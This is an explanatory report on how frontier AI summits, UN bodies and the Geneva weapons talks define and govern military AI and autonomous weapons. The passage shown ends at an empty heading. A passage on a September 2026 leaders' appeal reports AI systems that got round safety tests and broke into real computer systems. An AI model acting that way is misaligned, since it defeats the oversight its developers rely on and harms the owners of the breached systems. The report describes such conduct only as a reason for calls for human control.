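# Military AI, frontier safety summits and the demand for autonomous-weapons rules

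## Background: frontier summits, autonomous weapons and where each is discussed

Governments discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence in two largely separate sets of meetings. One is a series of summits on the most capable general-purpose AI models, each organised by a host country. The other takes place mostly within the United Nations and concerns weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the first summit declaration on what they called frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The same day in New York, the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental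 organisations that campaigns for a treaty, described it as the first resolution adopted on the subject.

*Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), records that the Bletchley summit dealt only with civilian uses of AI. It also records the votes in New York on the autonomous-weapons resolution. Some governments that endorsed the Bletchley declaration did not support the resolution. India voted against it, and China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The United States, Britain and France supported both, but backed the resolution only on condition that it named the existing talks in Geneva as the main forum. Three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American countries (Brazil and Chile) attended the summit.

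### Frontier AI, autonomous weapons and military AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The slightly wider definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also includes some narrow systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 may no longer count in 2026. The definition depends on what a model can do, not on who uses it.

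An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2024) says such weapons apply force on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human inputs". After a person launches the weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares their data with a stored description of a target, and the weapon strikes when the two match. The person who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

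The Israeli-made Harpy is an old and fairly simple autonomous weapon. It is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives into the radar without anyone approving that particular target. The American MQ-9 Reaper is a drone flown remotely by a crew on the ground, who watch its video, pick the target and fire the missile. The Israeli army's Gospel software goes through intelligence data and proposes buildings to bomb, and officers decide whether to bomb them. Neither the Reaper nor Gospel is an autonomous weapon, although critics of target-proposing software worry that a hurried officer may approve whatever it proposes.

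All three belong to military technology, only some of which is military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces. Most military AI is used for work other than weapons, such as sorting intelligence, planning supplies, scheduling maintenance or training soldiers. An autonomous weapon can also work without a frontier model, or much AI of any kind, as the Harpy does. It is hard to establish how far the newer, AI-guided weapons have spread. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely rolled out.

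Diplomats have spent years debating how to define autonomous weapons, partly because the definition decides which weapons any new rules would cover. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the AI chapter in SIPRI's latest yearbook, describes two of the disputes. In the first, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and warned that without the word "identify" it might cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, Britain and most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The second dispute is over the word "lethal" in the official UN term, "lethal autonomous weapons systems". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Most states wanted to remove it, because the rules might otherwise not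 cover weapons that only wound people or destroy property.

### The law of armed conflict and "human control"

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the states in the Geneva talks agree. Their dispute is about three of its rules. To see why, suppose a commander sends out a weapon to patrol ten kilometres of road for an hour and destroy any armoured vehicle it finds.

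The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. An autonomous weapon must therefore distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor or an ambulance, even in bad light and through dust. It must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, whose status depends more on their behaviour than on their shape.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for comparing the two. Destroying a tank on its way to a battle brings more military advantage than destroying one that has broken down, and a bus full of passengers may stop beside either tank after the weapon has been launched.

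Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do what is feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. If nobody is monitoring an autonomous weapon's attack, it is unclear who would call it off.

These duties fall on people. Much of the argument is about whether a commander can fulfil them by choosing a suitable road and hour in advance, or whether someone must make a judgement closer to the strike.

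"Human control" can mean several things. A person might approve every strike, supervise the weapon with the ability to stop it, or only set limits before launch on the area, duration and kinds of target. Some states hold that the law requires "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human. They cite a 2023 draft protocol whose fourteen sponsors included nine Latin American states, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Other states say that the human involvement needed depends on the circumstances. For example, a weapon that shoots down missiles over an empty sea raises fewer problems than one that targets vehicles in a town.

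In 2023 the chair of the Geneva talks proposed that users must be able, where feasible, to interrupt or disable an autonomous weapon. Boulanin reports that the United States and Britain objected that existing law sets no such requirement and that the proposal would hold these weapons to a higher standard than others. The states settled on a sentence saying that "control" is needed to comply with the three rules, and dropped the word "human". By 2025 most of them had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they still disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross thought the law already implicitly required it, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance.

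### The forums

The frontier summits began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The host chooses whom to invite, and there is no fixed membership or voting. Governments choose whether to endorse the final declaration, which creates no legal duties. In Paris in 2025, 62 states signed, along with the European Union and the African Union. The United States and Britain attended but declined to sign, and France had not invited Russia. The summits have also produced voluntary promises by AI companies and a scientific report on AI safety.

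The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate, as Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* explains. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists 128 parties in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. They meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. The CCW can produce legally binding protocols, which apply only to the states that accept them. One of these bans blinding laser weapons, and 111 states had joined it by March 2025.

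Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) has handled the CCW's work on autonomous weapons. Its members are government delegations, and it is open to all CCW parties. According to UNODA (2025), its mandate was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result would be a legally binding treaty. Support has grown in the group for a two-tier approach, which would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest.

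All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, including the many that have never joined the CCW. It decides by vote, and no decision needs more than a two-thirds majority. A disarmament resolution goes first to the First Committee and then to the full Assembly, so the same text can have two different tallies. These resolutions do not bind states, but they can order reports and meetings, and they can open treaty negotiations, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), affirmed that international law applies to them. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and 73 states sent them. When he asked a year later about other kinds of military AI, 31 replied. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous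 weapons than on other military AI.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is another series of summits, started by the Netherlands and South Korea. It covers all military AI and includes companies and academics as well as governments. The first meeting drew about 2,500 people, compared with the roughly 200 who usually attend the expert group. Of the 80 governments there, 57 endorsed a voluntary "call to action", though this figure may overstate support because the organisers listed governments as endorsers unless they opted out. Brazil, India and South Africa did not endorse it.

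| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier summits | Governments, companies and experts invited by the host | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary declarations, company commitments, scientific reports |
| CCW and its expert group | 128 parties; other states may observe | Consensus | Reports, principles, binding protocols for states that accept them |
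| General Assembly and First Committee | All 193 UN members | Vote | Non-binding resolutions, reports, a mandate to negotiate a treaty |
| REAIM | Participating governments, companies, academics and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse | Voluntary calls and guidance |

The UN also separates civilian from military AI in its newer bodies. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. States that want a weapons treaty could also negotiate one outside the UN, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did.

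### Timeline, 2013 to December 2026

- April 2013: Non-governmental organisations launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.
- November 2013: The CCW's parties agree to discuss autonomous weapons.
- May 2014: They hold their first informal meeting on the subject in Geneva.
- December 2016: They decide to set up the expert group.
- November 2017: The expert group meets for the first time.
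- November 2019: The CCW's parties adopt eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons.
- 15–16 February 2023: The Netherlands and South Korea hold the first REAIM summit in The Hague.
- 23–24 February 2023: Costa Rica hosts a Latin American and Caribbean conference on autonomous weapons.
- May 2023: The expert group agrees that states must not use such weapons if they cannot comply with humanitarian law.
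- 18 July 2023: The UN Security Council holds its first formal meeting on AI.
- 1 November 2023: Countries at the first frontier summit endorse the Bletchley Declaration.
- 1 November 2023: The First Committee approves its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- November 2023: The CCW's parties give the expert group its mandate to draft elements of an instrument.
- 22 December 2023: The full General Assembly adopts the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch reports.
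- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second frontier summit in Seoul.
- September 2024: South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit, also in Seoul.
- 2 December 2024: The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), its second resolution on the subject, passes by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.
- 24 December 2024: The Assembly adopts its first resolution on military AI in general.
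- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the third frontier summit in Paris, where some participants also adopt a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.
- 12–13 May 2025: Delegates from 96 states attend the Assembly's first consultations on autonomous weapons in New York.
- September 2025: Brazil tells the expert group, on behalf of 42 states, that they are ready to move towards negotiations.
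- 1 December 2025: The Assembly adopts a third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions; the United States votes against.
- 1 December 2025: The Assembly adopts a second resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.
- February 2026: Governments meet for the third REAIM summit, postponed from September 2025.
- February 2026: India hosts the fourth frontier summit in Delhi.
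- June 2026: The month set by the Assembly for three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva.
- 5 September 2026: Nearly 130 countries agree on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).
- Autumn 2026: States back a further Assembly resolution, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.
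- 16–21 November 2026: The CCW's review conference in Geneva extends the talks to 2028.
- 31 December 2026: António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations, is due to leave office as Secretary-General.

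## What the frontier summits left out

At the frontier summits, governments have mostly discussed weapons as something a terrorist or criminal might build with an AI model's help. Apart from a separate declaration that some of them adopted in Paris in 2025, the texts they agreed do not cover weapons used by armies. The organisers at Bletchley defined the subject so that it excluded military use without mentioning it, and those in Paris excluded it in a footnote. To include military use, a later host could drop the footnote but would have to rewrite the Bletchley definitions.

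### How the Bletchley definitions worked

The UK government set the summit's scope in advance in an introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which it updated the day before the summit opened. It first defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical or economic, to one person or to a whole nation. That definition is broad enough to cover any weapon, including a missile that hits the wrong lorry. The government then narrowed the scope by the kind of AI and the kind of danger.

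The officials were fairly permissive about the kind of AI the summit could discuss. It would concentrate on general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, but it could also consider "specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities. In the paper's glossary, narrow AI means a system designed for a specific task, which would include software that recognises tanks. The officials explained that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. If they had stopped there, it would have been easy to make a case for discussing autonomous weapons.

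Military AI fell outside the summits' scope mainly because officials named only two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control. Misuse meant that AI helps a "bad actor" to mount a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. A few lines later, officials described the task as combating "misuse of models by non-state actors". Loss of control meant that advanced systems might depart from the values and intentions people want them to follow. An army that uses AI as it intends falls under neither heading, because it is a state actor and its weapon does what the army bought it to do.

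The same officials openly set aside other harms. They thought national policy and existing international processes could better handle misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the mass automation of jobs. They pointed to work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, at the Council of Europe, in the Global Partnership on AI and in the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI. The paper does not include military use among the summit's subjects or the harms left to others, and its list of other forums omits both the CCW and REAIM. It does not mention that diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

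The declaration that governments then endorsed has no exclusion clause. The text the UK government published does not contain the words "weapon", "military" or "defence". It gives housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice as examples of areas of daily life where people already use AI. The signatories were most concerned about dangers in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation.

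The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI probably excludes the image-recognition software on a cheap drone. The definition includes narrow AI that could cause harm, but adds a condition about matching or exceeding the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The wording is ambiguous, though it seems more natural to apply that condition to narrow systems too. The declaration's description of risk is broader. It says substantial risks may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which in ordinary English would include a weapon attacking a tractor when its commander wanted to destroy a tank.

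The first day's discussions followed the same lines. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives the conclusions of eight roundtables, only one of which mentioned weapons. That group, which discussed misuse under Canada's industry minister, concluded that GPT-4 and similar systems made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. The group on loss of control, under Singapore's communications minister, came closer to the argument about autonomous weapons without mentioning them. It concluded that "there are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". Many supporters of a weapons treaty hold that view about the decision to kill, but the group applied it to over-reliance on AI in general. It also considered a pause in some frontier development.

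The one exception at Bletchley appears in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). After covering election lies, crime and bias, a passage on present-day harms lists the use of AI for military purposes as "one further risk noted". The chair added that military use was not the main subject on either day, and that Britain and other nations welcomed the REAIM summit of February 2023. The summary does not record who raised the matter or what they said.

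This slightly qualifies Boulanin's finding that the summit "did not touch on military end-use", since at least one participant evidently did. His finding still holds for the agenda and for what the governments agreed, because the summary is Britain's own account and no action followed from the remark. The passage also named a forum for military AI, which the scope paper had not done. It named REAIM, whose outcomes are voluntary, and the chair did not mention the talks in Geneva.

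Military AI was a subject of diplomacy in London that week, but outside the summit. In a speech in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that more countries had signed a non-binding American declaration on military AI (*The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, carried by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank).

The Bletchley summit did address violence and international security. Boulanin treats it as the place where states could discuss the dangers of civilian AI to peace, including its misuse for violent purposes, while REAIM dealt with the use of AI by armed forces. The two differed largely in who was using the AI. The Bletchley agenda covered a terrorist designing a pathogen with a chatbot, for example, but not an air force using AI to aim a bomb.

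### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Weapons first appeared in an agreed summit text in Seoul in May 2024, when ministers warned in a joint statement that a frontier model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The wording is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but it keeps the British scope paper's assumption that the dangerous user is someone other than a government.

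In Paris nine months later, the organisers put the exclusion in writing. A footnote to the title of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reads: "this Statement relates to civil applications and use of AI only". The drafters presented this as continuing "the approach of previous Summits". That was a fair description of practice at the earlier summits, but it was not quite accurate about the Bletchley Declaration, which had no such limit in its text and left readers to infer one.

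Unlike the Bletchley definitions, the footnote classifies AI by use, whatever the technology. The Paris statement therefore covers a simple program for sorting X-rays but not the most capable language model when an army uses it to plan an attack. The statement also placed much less emphasis on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration had. Its priorities were access to AI, innovation, employment, sustainability and international cooperation.

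The signatories called for global reflection on AI governance, including "respect of international laws including humanitarian law and human rights law". The mention of humanitarian law is odd because the footnote limits the text to civil uses, where the law of armed conflict rarely applies. There are marginal cases, such as a company whose civilian AI service ends up supporting a war, and perhaps some delegations wanted the reference for its own sake. But the footnote makes the reference hard to use as a commitment about weapons.

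Some states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons signed the statement even though it covered only civil AI. They included Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Uruguay, which had been among the fourteen sponsors of the 2023 draft protocol on autonomous weapons, as well as Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. The statement did not require them to give up their position in the weapons talks.

Britain did not sign the statement. A government spokesperson quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* said it lacked practical detail on global governance, and the government also thought it did not adequately address harder questions of national security. This does not show that Britain wanted to discuss autonomous weapons. At Bletchley, British officials had approached security mainly in terms of cyber attacks, biological attacks and loss of control.

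India moved the series further towards economic development. It organised the Delhi summit of February 2026 around seven themes: skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, efficiency and resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. None of them concerns the armed forces. Safety was only one of the seven, so there was even less occasion to raise military use than at Bletchley, where safety had been the whole subject.

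### The Paris declaration on AI-enabled weapons

The main exception is also from Paris, where a smaller group of states adopted a Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-Enabled Weapon Systems during the 2025 summit. On 10 February the French defence ministry also held Military Talks at the École Militaire as a side event. Sofia Romansky, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) who spoke there, argues in HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* that the summit broke with the status quo by addressing military uses directly.

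She counts 26 signatories to the declaration, "primarily European", compared with about 60 states for the civil statement. *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, France's submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI, gives 28 supporting countries. *Amendement N° AE2* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026), by a group of French deputies, refers to France and about thirty others. The counts may differ because some states joined late. Whichever number is right, most of the Latin American and African states that had been asking for rules on these weapons did not join the declaration.

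The central promise, in France's summary, is that the signatories will not authorise an autonomous weapon to make life-and-death decisions if it operates totally outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The word "totally" could make this promise very narrow. An officer might order a soldier to launch a weapon into a marked area for half an hour, leaving the weapon to pick its own target. The signatories could reasonably hold that this weapon is not totally outside human control, because there is a chain of command and people have controlled the time, the place and the type of target, even though nobody approved the strike. On that reading, the promise excludes only a weapon that fights without any human direction, which few commanders would want anyway.

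The French deputies, from the left-wing party La France insoumise, describe the declaration as a commitment never to use lethal autonomous weapons, which is a stronger promise than the sentence they quote. They may have noticed this, because they add that the commitment needs to become more precise and have practical effects. Their amendment, adopted in July 2026, added a reference to the declaration to a parliamentary resolution on a binding treaty, so the declaration has had some use in France as an argument for going further.

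The Paris signatories also made a commitment that extends beyond weapons. According to the passage that Saintoul and colleagues quote, humans are to remain responsible for developing, deploying and using military AI applications. That would cover much of what France lists in its UN submission, such as software that helps staff officers plan operations, a system that sorts underwater sound for specialist listeners, and a tool that warns instructors when a trainee pilot is struggling. On this point the signatories went further than the Geneva talks, which concern only autonomous weapons.

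The Paris declaration on military AI is still a short political promise with no means of checking compliance. Romansky, who welcomed the attention to military AI, says that neither Paris text sets up concrete and immediate governance measures. The organisers also treated civil and military AI separately. The large civil statement kept its footnote, while military AI got its own declaration and event, backed by a smaller group of governments.

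### Two leaders' texts from autumn 2026

Concern about losing control of frontier models grew sharply in 2026, but two texts from outside the summit series suggest that the talk of human control has spread to weapons only in passing, if at all.

On 21 September 2026, leaders including the Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president issued an appeal (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)). They were reacting to AI systems that had got round safety tests, exploited software flaws and broken into real computer systems. They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that people must develop and use it in line with international law. Read alone, these requirements would apply to armies as well as companies, because the leaders did not limit them to civil uses.

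The demands that follow are narrower, and none mentions weapons. The leaders ask companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The list of signatories also suggests that the leaders had AI models in mind, because Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, which abstained on the first autonomous-weapons resolution in 2023, both endorsed this call for human control. Kenya and South Africa signed too, but no Latin American leader had by publication.

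Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine AI companies signed a longer text in Paris. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also named the risks of "growing autonomy" in AI models and of loss of control, but did not mention military use.

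The omission of autonomous weapons from the AI safety text is more noticeable because governments signed it on 9 November, a week before the CCW's review conference opened in Geneva with those weapons on its agenda. Four of the nine governments were plainly aware of the issue. Bruun and colleagues list Finland, France, Norway and Sierra Leone among those that had joined Brazil's 2025 statement in favour of moving towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, and Sierra Leone had also sponsored the 2023 draft protocol.

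In the Dutch government's text, AI developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Britain signed that text, although it had objected to the similar proposal for autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2023. The two positions are compatible. The developers made a voluntary promise, whereas the Geneva proposal concerned what the law requires. It may also be impossible to recall a munition in its last seconds of flight.

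### The scientific reports

Participants at Bletchley also supported a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition covers general-purpose AI and concentrates on emerging risks at the frontier of its capabilities. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Weapons appear chiefly under malicious use, where the report assesses how far AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyber attacks.

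The report covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes most existing autonomous weapons. A drone that recognises vehicles with a small, specialised program is outside its scope, however dangerous the drone may be. An army that used a general-purpose model to help choose targets would be using technology the report covers, but the report has no chapter on military use.

The mandate of the UN's own scientific panel is limited to the "non-military domain". Bruun and colleagues therefore place the panel among efforts to understand what civilian AI means for peace and security. It can study how a civilian chatbot might worsen a conflict, but not how reliably a weapon's software distinguishes soldiers from civilians. As a result, neither of the two main international assessments of AI is designed to provide the evidence that negotiators of a weapons treaty would want.

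### Military exclusions in law and UN resolutions

The summits followed a common practice in leaving out the armed forces. Lawmakers who drafted binding AI rules in the same years also excluded them, usually more explicitly.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act still applies to a company that sells the same surveillance drone to an army and a fire brigade. The recitals, which explain the law, describe public international law as the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves the matter to the forums where states have yet to agree on a treaty.

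In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a binding convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes matters relating to national defence, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 already keeps them out of its work. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still respect international law. The British officials who prepared Bletchley had named the Council of Europe as one of the places that would deal with AI's other harms, but it could not deal with harms caused by armed forces.

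In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American initiative on AI for sustainable development, without a vote. The resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, which its preamble limits to systems "in the non-military domain". The Assembly has since taken up military AI in separate resolutions, but the EU and the Council of Europe have no companion law for the military AI that their own AI rules exclude.

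These clauses set different boundaries. The EU exempts systems according to their purpose and keeps mixed-purpose products within the law. The Council of Europe excludes a whole field of government activity. The resolution's term, "non-military domain", is the vaguest of the three and leaves unclear whether the resolution covers an ordinary AI office assistant bought by an army.

### One munition, text by text

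A small flying munition illustrates these differences. It carries a camera, an explosive charge and a chip that runs image-recognition software. The maker trained the software on thousands of pictures of armoured vehicles, and it can't do anything except recognise them. A national army buys the munition, and a soldier acting on orders launches it towards an area of five square kilometres. It circles, finds a shape that matches, and dives without anyone approving the particular target. This is an autonomous weapon in the sense used at the UN.

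| Text | Does it cover the army's munition? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley scope paper, 2023 | No | The risks are misuse by non-state actors and loss of control |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Doubtful | No military exclusion, but narrow AI probably has to rival the most advanced models |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | The weapons are chemical or biological, and the users non-state actors |
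| Paris civil statement, 2025 | No | Civil uses only |
| Paris weapons declaration, 2025 | Yes, but probably allows it | The promise concerns weapons totally outside human control |
| Delhi summit themes, 2026 | No | No theme on armed forces |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | Only in general terms | Human control of "AI", but specific demands only for frontier models |
| Paris declaration on AI safety, November 2026 | No | Frontier models only |
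| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | General-purpose AI only |
| EU AI Act | No | Exclusively military purpose |
| Council of Europe convention | No | National defence |
| Resolution 78/265 and the UN scientific panel | No | Non-military domain |

Only the Paris weapons declaration clearly covers the munition, and it would probably permit this use. Humanitarian law still applies to every attack the army makes, and the General Assembly's non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons also concern this munition.

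The answers change if a militia builds the same munition and a frontier chatbot writes the targeting code. This case fits the Bletchley scope paper almost word for word, because the militia is a non-state actor and AI has helped it develop a dangerous technology. Governments at the summit could have discussed the militia's drone at length while treating the army's identical one as outside their subject, even though the explosion would be the same.

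Now suppose the army replaces the image-recognition software with a frontier model that interprets the whole scene and chooses among possible targets. The limit to general-purpose AI would no longer exclude this case. The developer's promises to test the model would apply to it as a product, as would the EU's rules for general-purpose models if the developer sells it in Europe. But the AI Act would still not cover the weapon itself, and the Paris footnote would still exclude the army's use. The developer could therefore have duties concerning the model while no AI-specific rule governed the model's use to select people or vehicles for attack.

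In the last variation, a police force buys the munition to stop vehicles at a roadblock. Policing is not national defence and for most purposes is not military, so the AI Act would now apply, though it has no provision written for weapons. The Council of Europe convention would also apply in countries that have joined it, unless the government could show that it was protecting national security. Resolution 78/265 would cover the system too. The Geneva talks, however, are mainly about humanitarian law and therefore about armed conflict. Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed the 2025 consultations in New York partly because they could discuss what autonomous weapons would mean for human rights in law enforcement.

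## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

By September 2026, 130 states had expressed general support for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts every state that has spoken in favour since the monitoring began.

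Latin American, Caribbean and West African governments called for a treaty in three regional declarations in 2023 and 2024, but their concerns differed. The Caribbean and West African governments wrote a good deal about gangs, traffickers and terrorists, who get less attention in Geneva, where diplomats mostly discuss armies.

### The regional declarations

Costa Rica hosted the first of the regional conferences in February 2023. 33 countries issued the resulting Belén Communiqué, according to *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 states from the region attended, so a few governments may have endorsed the text without attending.

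The governments promised to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" containing both prohibitions and regulations. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch quote the governments' reasons in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The governments called meaningful human control "paramount", both to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure that individuals and states answer for what they do. They also invoked the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience apply to cases that no treaty rule covers.

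They wanted to discuss the subject in "other multilateral fora" as well as the CCW. This mattered to several Caribbean states because, as Article 36 points out, they are not represented in the CCW. Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, was also impatient with the pace, telling an earlier meeting that "we cannot wait any longer" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

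The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration on 6 September 2023, at a conference in Port of Spain hosted by its agency for crime and security. CARICOM complained that war and humanitarian law had dominated the global discussion, and said its members would add the view of countries with particular geography and domestic security problems. Their declaration asks for a treaty that takes account of the diversion of these weapons to armed groups and terrorists, and of the effects on policing and border control. Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador recounts in *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons* (Sanders, 2023) that he told the conference autonomous weapons pose "a clear and present danger to the Caribbean".

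CARICOM's members also specified what a treaty should ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes their commitment to seek a prohibition on "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems that can use force without meaningful human control. They wanted to prohibit systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons" as well, and to regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots was a partner in the conference, and the campaign also uses some of the declaration's vocabulary, such as "digital dehumanisation". But the governments chose to adopt the declaration, and its passages on gangs and borders reflect their own concerns.

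West African governments met in Freetown in April 2024 for what Sierra Leone's president called "the first African regional gathering on Autonomous Weapons Systems" (Bio, 2024, *Keynote Address*). In a communiqué written in the name of the member states of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the delegates committed themselves to supporting urgent negotiation of a binding treaty and working towards a common regional position (ECOWAS, 2024, *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects*).

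The delegates began with the recent history of their region, where conflict, terrorism and internal disturbances had been "exacerbated by the inadequate international regulation of arms traffic and weapons systems". They feared that autonomous weapons would become "increasingly easy to replicate" and pass to transnational criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups. They were also concerned about an arms race and the escalation of conflicts, which could undo efforts to build peace through economic and political integration. They did not oppose AI itself, and wrote that it could support growth and improve lives if countries developed and shared it fairly.

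Africa as a whole has been less consistent. The African Group, through which African states speak jointly at the UN, called for a binding treaty in 2021, as ECOWAS recalls. In October 2025 the Group's chair, Guinea-Bissau's ambassador Sane, told the First Committee that armies must keep people in control and accountable whenever they use new technology (Sane, 2025, *African Group Statement*). This principle covers far more than weapons, but he did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a second speech that month, he recalled the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, which is slightly weaker than making the call himself (Sane, 2025, *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*). The Group's members in the CCW were firmer in 2026. Automated Decision Research reports that they supported a binding treaty in March and, at the expert group's last session, called its draft text "a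 sufficient foundation for negotiations".

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, has been more cautious. In its *Communiqué* (2026), adopted in April, ministers backed rules that follow humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control". They did not call for a weapons treaty, and spent more of the text on African control of AI technology, data and investment. In another communiqué, the Council asked for a common African position on AI in warfare and stressed the regulation of "autonomous weapons such as drones", a loose phrase, since crews fly many drones remotely. In *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), Dersso and Habu, analysts at Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, suggest that the Council could consider autonomous weapons more fully.

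### Legal judgement and responsibility

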